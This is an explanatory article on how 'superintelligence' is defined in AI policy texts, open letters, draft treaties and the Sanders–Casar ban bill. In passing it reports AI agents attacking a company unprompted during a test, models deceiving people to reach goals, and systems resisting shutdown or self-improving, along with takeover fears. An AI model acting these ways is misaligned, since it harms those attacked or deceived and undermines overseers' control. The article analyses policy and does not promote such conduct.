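# The word "superintelligence" in AI policy: warnings, red lines and the rules for today's systems

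## What does "superintelligence" mean, and what can a policy text do with the word?

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and in the same week President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage it. Sanders and Casar meant a future machine that exceeds human cognitive ability, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump, however, was using the word as a new name for artificial intelligence as a whole, Mint reported in *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

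Superintelligence, also called "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Policy writers mostly use the word for a level of AI that does not yet exist, which they warn about or propose to ban. The capitalised, two-word "Super Intelligence" is a separate and much broader term. Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used it as its name for everything the law calls artificial intelligence, regardless of ability.

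### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to a level on a scale

The idea predates the policy debate by decades. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The usual name today for AI systems developing better AI systems, with little or no human input, is recursive self-improvement.

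Good was in favour of building such a machine. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. He expected it to be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The people who now ask for a ban doubt that it would be so docile.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title. He defined it, roughly, as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition replaces Good's "all" with "virtually all" and "machine" with "intellect", which can include an enhanced biological brain. Policy writers have generally adopted Bostrom's word but, like Good, use it to mean a machine.

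In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind defined superintelligence as part of a grid for rating AI systems. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does against adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks over which it does so. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". Artificial superintelligence is superhuman performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at the lowest AI level, "emerging", and marked every higher general level "not yet achieved". Those ratings are now out of date, but the grid is still useful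 for sorting definitions.

### The three parts of a definition

Each of these definitions compares a machine with people, and any such comparison has three parts: the people, the range of tasks, and the margin by which the machine must outperform them. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask explicitly which tasks and which humans to use, and their answers set a very high bar. Two policy texts are worth comparing with the research definitions: the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

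| Source | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom | humans | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| Morris and colleagues | every human | a wide range of non-physical tasks | any lead |
| Future of Life Institute | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" |
| Scher and colleagues | humans | all cognitive tasks | "substantially" |
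| Genewein and colleagues | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | virtually all tasks of human interest | a reliable lead, in perhaps a tenth of the time |

The definitions are worded alike, but small changes in wording make a large difference. Suppose a drafter starts with a strict definition that requires a system to be better than every expert, at nearly all cognitive tasks, by a wide margin.

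The chess engine Stockfish comfortably beats every human player, so it meets the conditions on people and margin, but it fails the condition on range because it only plays chess. If the drafter wrote "at a cognitive task" instead of "at nearly all cognitive tasks", Stockfish would count as a superintelligence, and a ban would cover a program that people run on their phones. Morris and colleagues avoid this by classing Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. Genewein and colleagues likewise rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

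A human-level general system does most cognitive work about as well as an average person, so it has the range the definition requires but performs worse than experts. The definition would cover it if the drafter made the average person the comparison and required the system only to match that person. Loosening the range could have the same result. AI abilities are uneven, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level system to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. A definition that said "many tasks" might therefore cover it even if the comparison were still with experts.

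A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would be superintelligent on the 2023 scale, where any lead is enough, but probably not on Good's definition, which requires the machine to be far ahead. It also wouldn't meet the definition of Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on a single problem for ten years, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2023 scale and the Genewein definition both come from Google DeepMind papers, so the standard rose within one company in under three years. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers.

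Genewein and colleagues also limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. Without a cutoff date, the standard of "human performance" would rise as people's tools improved. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. None of the other definitions in the table sets a cutoff date, though a statute that stayed in force for twenty years would arguably need one.

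The phrase "all humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean people field by field or each person as a whole. A machine that only equals the best specialist in each field would not outperform those specialists in their own fields, but no single person could match it across all fields, since nobody is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it falls short of their own definition.

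Margin is the part that authors most often leave to an adverb. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is an exception and offers a formula. For each family of tasks, an assessor takes the machine's average quality score, q_A, subtracts the average of a panel of human experts, q_H, and divides by the standard error of the difference, σ:

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

The machine wins that family if m reaches a chosen value, e.g. 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% statistical confidence. This tests whether the lead is real, not how large it is. Suppose the machine leads by one point on average and the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of ten points. Over 100 tasks the standard error is 1, so m is 1 and the machine fails. Over 400 tasks the standard error is 0.5, so m is 2 and the machine passes with the same one-point lead. A legislator who wrote "significantly"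 to mean "by a lot" would not want this test. The scale also requires sustained self-improvement before a system counts as superintelligent, a condition that is not part of the three-part comparison.

### AGI and frontier models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Most authors place it below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, for example, set it at the level of the median human. But definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues match to their "exceptional" level, one step below the top. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. That is close to what other authors call superintelligence, so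 a rule about AGI has to be read using the rule's own definition.

The term "frontier model" compares AI models with each other rather than with humans. It refers to one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are far more capable. Since some models are always the most capable of their time, a law on frontier models has something to regulate on the day it takes effect, whereas a law on superintelligence alone might have nothing to regulate for years. A frontier model could one day also be superintelligent.

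### Four jobs for one word

A document can contain the word "superintelligence" and still regulate something else. Whether it regulates superintelligence depends on where the word appears and how it is used. The example sentences below are invented.

| Job | Usual place | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | title | "This Act may be cited as the Superintelligence Prevention Act." |
| Motivating | preamble or findings | "Parliament finds that superintelligence could escape human control." |
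| Warning | open letter, speech or declaration | "Governments must act before somebody builds a superintelligence." |
| Triggering a duty | operative provision | "No person shall train a superintelligent system, as section 2 defines it." |

An operative provision is the part of a text that commands, forbids or permits. Only the sentence about training a system is operative. It forbids any person to train the system, and a regulator could enforce it once the Act had a penalty. An open letter has no legal force, however many people sign it. Titles and findings do not ordinarily create a duty that the operative part lacks, but a court may consult them when an operative word is unclear.

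A bill can mention superintelligence in its findings without using the word to define what it regulates. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, uses the word twice, both times in quotations in its findings. One is a sentence that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023, and the other is from the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. The moratorium itself applies to building and upgrading data centres that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also applies to those that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks. Deleting both quotations would not change which sites the moratorium covers. A company that trained a superintelligence in a data centre it already had, without upgrading it, would not breach the moratorium.

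American bills can also state their motivation in a "sense of Congress" clause. Senator Josh Hawley put one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), stating that advancing AI brings both opportunities and significant risks. The clause requires nothing of anybody, so the bill needs a separate binding provision to achieve its stated purpose of requiring the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme.

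How much a vague definition matters also depends on what the word is used for. In a title or a warning, "significantly" does little harm, because readers can agree with the general point. In an operative provision, somebody may lose a licence or go to prison over it, and a developer has to know beforehand whether the rule will cover a planned system. Drafters who want a workable rule often look for a trigger that is easier to check.

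### Binding texts, red lines and compute thresholds

Even an operative provision has legal effect only in a binding text. A statute in force binds the people it covers, and a treaty in force binds the states that have joined it. A bill does not bind anyone before the legislature passes it, nor does a draft treaty before states adopt it. Declarations, industry pledges and companies' safety frameworks (published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt) are voluntary, even if they use "shall" and "must" throughout. The legal effect of a sentence therefore depends on both its place in the text and the legal status of the whole text.

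A red line is a use, behaviour or capability that a text rules out permanently, whatever the benefit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set a red line on a use when he told the General Assembly that killer robots "must have no place in our future", as Mint reported. A red line on a behaviour might forbid an AI system to copy itself onto outside computers without permission, and one on a capability might forbid any system that can design a new pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's statement asks for something weaker, a ban that would end with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

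A threshold is a stated condition that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban when met. It need not refer to superintelligence, and it often refers to computing power instead. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is a limit on their total number. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. Running without pause at 10^15 operations a second, a single chip would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand such chips would need less than twelve days.

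Scher and colleagues use compute this way in a draft agreement that has superintelligence in its title but sets numerical limits on training. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the upper limit, though nobody would call it a superintelligence. The draft restricts large training runs as a precursor, meaning something that could lead to superintelligence. Automated AI research is another precursor, for the reason Good gave in 1965, and Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities advancing before any AGI system can do such research.

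A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, whereas many capabilities become visible only afterwards. But compute is a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues estimate the long-run improvement in training methods at about threefold a year. At that rate, a run just under 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years' time what takes nine times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues expect this change and would let the parties revise the numbers. They set the limit low because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

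## What do the public warnings and calls for a ban ask for?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known call for a ban on superintelligence. After one paragraph of context, the statement calls in a single sentence for a prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it. It sets no compute threshold and names no precursor to superintelligence. Most other public appeals since 2023 ask for less than a ban, and several do not use the word "superintelligence".

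### The Statement, clause by clause

The Statement defines superintelligence only once, in passing, in its context paragraph. According to the Future of Life Institute, many leading AI companies openly aim to build a superintelligence within ten years, meaning a system able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition describes the companies' stated goal. The demand itself contains no definition, so readers have to assume that the prohibition covers the same thing.

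*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, now dated March 2026 on its website, defines superintelligence more loosely. It requires a system to outperform all humans only at "most cognitive tasks" and omits the word "significantly". A system that narrowly beat the best people at six tasks in ten would count under the press release but not under the Statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the wording "vastly more capable than humans" and gave no range of tasks.

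A "prohibition" is stronger than a "pause" because it has no end date. It covers development, so a company that built a superintelligence but never released it would still break the ban. Existing AI products would not be affected. The context paragraph opens by praising "innovative AI tools", and Hardin says the signatories want controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". The Statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition. It is presumably addressed to governments, since only they can prohibit something by law, but it leaves open whether national laws would be enough or a treaty is needed.

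The Statement calls for a ban that is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban after both were met without contradicting the Statement.

The meaning of "safely" is also unclear. The concerns in the context paragraph range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. Scientists might agree that superintelligence would not kill anyone but still expect it to make human labour worthless. Whether that would satisfy the consensus condition depends on whether "safely" covers economic obsolescence.

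In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions, faith groups and AI campaigners issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its clause on superintelligence, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for a prohibition until there is consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably". The earlier Statement has "will" instead of "can". If scientists agreed that a safe method existed but doubted that companies in a race would use it, that would meet the Declaration's condition on safety but not the Statement's.

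Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the Statement, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Hardin quotes him in the press release describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, is blunter in the same press release, saying that "experts want to ban it". Russell's description is a fair reading of the consensus condition, which resembles the rule that keeps a new drug off the market until trials show that it is safe. That rule is not considered a ban on medicine. But the Statement also requires public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Even if every scientist in the field vouched for a design, the prohibition would stay in place if the public still objected.

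The signatories also differ on whether the ban should ever end. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, told Hardin what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever develop it controllably, and the conditional prohibition is permanent. Both views fit the statement's wording, which probably helped it attract so many signatories.

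### Who signed, and how many

More than 700 people had signed the Statement when it came out, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. By the end of the month, almost 65,000 had signed, according to a newsletter from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute. Its title, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, rounds the figure up.

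The current number of signatures is uncertain. The Statement's website gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 for the same text. Both figures come from the institute, which organised the Statement. It checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes.

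The range of signatories is better established than their number. Hardin lists five Nobel laureates among the first to sign, and the newsletter reports eight by the end of October. Political figures who signed include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the Pope's adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

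### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had proposed a different limit two and a half years earlier. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. The word "superintelligence" occurs only in its references, in the title of Bostrom's book. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

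GPT-4 already existed, so developers could compare their plans with a real product. But the letter did not define "more powerful", and a model can use more compute than GPT-4 while scoring lower on some tests. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. CyberScoop reported that the leading companies did not pause.

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis objected to where the letter set its limit. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, he argued that it would stop OpenAI, which had the most powerful model, from advancing while competitors caught up, many of them with ties to the letter's signatories. Any cap set at the level of the best existing product has this effect. A ban on superintelligence avoids it as long as no company has superintelligence, because every developer is then below the limit.

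The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared two months after the pause letter. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it should be for pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention superintelligence, set a limit on AI, propose a measure or address anybody in particular. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this fear and to create "common knowledge" of how many shared it. The Future of Life Institute also used the phrase "common knowledge" in 2025 to explain the purpose of its own Statement, but that Statement included a demand.

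### "Pacing" instead of a ban

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,386 by 6 October, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026).

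The letter does not use the word "superintelligence". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the full text, which warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Its one request is that the US government support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow down but do not ask anyone to do so yet. As Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the government would help build the tools in case they ever become necessary.

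Employees ask Washington for this instead of their own employers because the companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A private agreement between the companies could solve that problem, but competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

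Because the letter left out the word "superintelligence", people with very different hopes could sign it. Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI employee who looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and another who thinks the world may urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's models hacking other companies or future models replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

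Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of them. In September 2026 he went further, writing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI systems are increasingly building their successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

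Amodei's plan has three steps, none of which mentions superintelligence:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
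3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models show such behaviour, so he argues that an extra year or two of study would be worth having. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks legislators for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

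Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the September essay and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed it, but expected research to continue at the same speed while companies held back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's first worry, since AI systems can build their successors inside a company that releases nothing.

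In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should set its own speed when Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wants governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment. But because laws take time, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karpf's objection is strongest during that interim, when the companies would write the rules and only evaluators they had invited would check compliance.

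### The campaign for an outright ban

Some of the bluntest warnings use the word "superintelligence" without proposing a rule. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes both men.

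Andrea Miotti's non-profit ControlAI lobbies members of the British Parliament and the US Congress to ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti used Coxon's resignation to argue that governments should ban it worldwide. He points to a bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain on 8 September with cross-party support. ControlAI has also given its own draft bill to US congressional offices of both parties.

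Miotti thinks that pacing "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". His definition of superintelligence helps explain why. He means swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". If loss of control is part of the definition, extra time can only postpone it. Amodei treats control as a research problem that more time could help solve. They disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether anyone could ever make such a system safe.

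Their demands overlap on one point, limits on recursive self-improvement. On 28 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's policy director responded to a declaration by heads of state by calling for pressure on companies to limit its use immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). The institute, which organised the best-known call for a ban, was now also asking for limits on something companies do today, and Amodei wants limits on the same activity.

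| Text | Uses "superintelligence"? | Asks for | Asks whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | only in a cited book title | six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments |
| Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | no | priority for reducing extinction risk | nobody in particular |
| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | yes | a prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | not stated, presumably governments |
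| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | no | tools for slowing down later | the US government |
| September essay, Amodei, 2026 | not in its three steps | slower progress under outside scrutiny | companies and governments |
| ControlAI's campaign, Miotti, September 2026 | yes | a worldwide prohibition | governments |

### Who would lift the ban, who would enforce it, and what would it stop?

When the Statement came out, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it gave no detail on how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, the Center for AI Safety reported, that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that the world needed a plan for one. This suggests that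 he and Alexander both thought the details still needed to be worked out, though it does not show that Ball now supports a ban.

That work includes deciding who may declare the conditions met. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, or what share of scientists would count as one. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, so the result of a vote among experts might depend on who was eligible. Public buy-in is no easier to establish. The institute released an opinion poll with the Statement, but it covered only Americans, and the ban would apply worldwide.

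Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20% and those who put it above 90%, which is clearly not a consensus on safety. The lack of a procedure for judging consensus therefore matters little for now, but it would become a serious problem if, say, four in five experts came to agree on safety and a company had a system ready to train.

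A different fear is that whoever enforced a worldwide ban could abuse that power. The enforcer would need to be able to find out what happens in every large data centre and stop it, and could, for instance, exempt a project of its own. Mowshowitz reports that opponents of *Pacing the Frontier* warned of "international tyranny" even though the letter asks only for tools. Daniel Faggella, who supports the letter, agrees that tyranny is one terrible extreme, but he sees releasing uncontrollable AGI in all directions as another. Mowshowitz himself replies that governments that prepare nothing now will have to coordinate later by much worse means.

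The campaigners' proposals distribute power differently. Miotti would begin with agreements between pairs of countries and have the United States and its allies deter everyone else. This would require no world authority, but states would have to threaten one another. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that popular YouTube creators launched in October 2026, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The campaign also proposes tracking specialised chips and setting up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Diario TI. That agency sends inspectors and reports violations but has no force of its own. A similar body for AI would be less dangerous than a world police force, but it would depend on powerful states to act on its findings.

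The Statement also leaves open which research would have to stop. A laboratory could build superintelligence without having a project by that name. One team might make training more efficient, another might let AI agents write most of its code, and a third might train a larger model to study whether it deceives its users. Each of these projects could bring superintelligence closer.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration would also forbid designs that let AI systems copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* for preventing the development of AGI as well as superintelligence. A laboratory that followed his proposal would have to stop well before it reached anything the Statement prohibits.

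## How do bills and draft treaties define what they would ban?

The Statement on Superintelligence did not specify which systems and research a ban would cover. Legislators have to specify both, because a court cannot convict anyone without knowing what the law forbids. The best-known attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI until safety rules exist, and create a federal department to enforce both.

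Sanders had taken a less direct approach in March with S. 4214, a moratorium on data centres that quotes the Statement only in its findings. Under the U.S. Senate text, the moratorium would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The September bill, presumably the kind of law he had in mind, uses "superintelligence" in its operative part, where a poor definition could send the wrong person to prison or allow a system the bill was meant to ban.

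### Two definitions in three weeks

Sanders and Casar published one definition when they announced their bill on 3 September and a different one when they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary for the announcement, covers any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also include any system powerful enough to disempower humanity, whatever its general abilities.

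| Element | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over humans | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Hidden ability | counts if a system "can easily be modified" to show it | not mentioned |
| Power over humanity | can "plan and execute" its disempowerment | can "destroy or disempower" it |
| Power over the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

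The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. AGI usually means AI that only matches humans, so the earlier wording would have banned AGI as a form of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day the proposal was announced, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, the earlier wording would have banned it.

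Sanders and Casar may not have meant to ban systems that merely equal human intelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office that accompanied the summary, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". But it also extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which a system could have without being especially intelligent.

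The new wording is clearer than the old, since "most" means more than half, while "a broad range" could mean thirty fields out of a hundred. But the result still depends on how an assessor divides human knowledge into domains. Suppose a model outperforms people in 12 of 20 domains, or 60%. If nine of those 12 are branches of mathematics and programming, another assessor might count them as one domain. The model would then be ahead in 4 of 12 domains, or a third, and it would be legal.

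Neither version specifies which humans to use for the comparison, although a model might beat the average person in most fields and lose to specialists in nearly all of them. Neither version requires a wide margin, so a system slightly better than people in just over half of all fields would meet the September 23 wording. The Statement on Superintelligence would require a system to be significantly better than everyone at essentially everything.

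The earlier phrase about systems that "can easily be modified" would let a regulator count what a model could do after a final, inexpensive round of training or with added software tools. Without it, a company could train a very capable model, hold back that last step, and truthfully report that the system did not exceed human performance. The word "easily" is hard to apply because developers routinely find inexpensive ways to improve a finished model, and a company can't know in advance which ones they will find.

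Accounts of the introduced bill differ slightly in how they describe a banned system's power over humanity. The press release describes a system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The Associated Press, which received the bill first, describes a system able "to plan and execute" that destruction or disempowerment, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times. A program that designs a deadly virus when a user asks for one arguably has the capability to destroy humanity but doesn't plan or execute anything, so whether the ban covers it could depend on the words "plan and execute".

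Dropping "undermining" improves the definition, however it is read. A network of chatbots that spread false rumours about an election could be said to undermine the government, but few people would call it superintelligent.

### The pause and the precursors would apply first

The House version of the bill would pause work on any "advanced" system, which generally means one trained with at least 10^25 operations, The Standard reports. Most of the bill's immediate effect would therefore not depend on how it defines superintelligence. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year. If training methods keep improving, the secretary would have to keep lowering it to cover systems of the same ability.

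During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), or deploy an unreleased one. A model already on sale could apparently stay on sale. Read literally, though, the pause would stop its maker from making it more capable and also from retraining it to remove a dangerous fault. A narrow exception for safety repairs would solve that last problem.

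The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required rules. AI companies would therefore have an unusual reason to want their regulator well-funded and well-staffed. If Congress refused to fund the department, or the president nominated nobody to run it, the pause would continue indefinitely, even if they didn't intend that.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three examples: being able to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the release of 23 September, he described the target as AI's capacity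 "to develop new AI instead of humans".

Deception is the broadest of the three. A language model can deceive humans by playing a bluffing game well or by writing a convincing excuse for missing work. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that companies and Britain's AI Security Institute have disclosed cases of unprompted behaviour by AI models, one of which involved deceiving people or systems to reach a goal. If the capacity for deception is enough, the precursor ban would cover most of today's chatbots, and the sponsors' more careful definition of superintelligence would not exempt any of them. A workable rule would need to state how much deception counts, about what, and in whose interest.

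Self-improvement raises a similar question of degree. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" suggests that AI would be allowed to help researchers but not replace them. But at many companies, an AI system writes the code, runs the tests and proposes the next experiment while a person approves the results. The phrase does not make clear whether this counts as AI developing new AI instead of humans or alongside them.

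The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Companies would have to submit plans to it before development and get its approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. The department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The last duty is odd, since a system that counts as superintelligence because it could disempower humanity could presumably also resist a federal department. To work, the ban would have to prevent such a system from being built. This is the best argument for restricting precursors, even if the sponsors' list of them is too broad.

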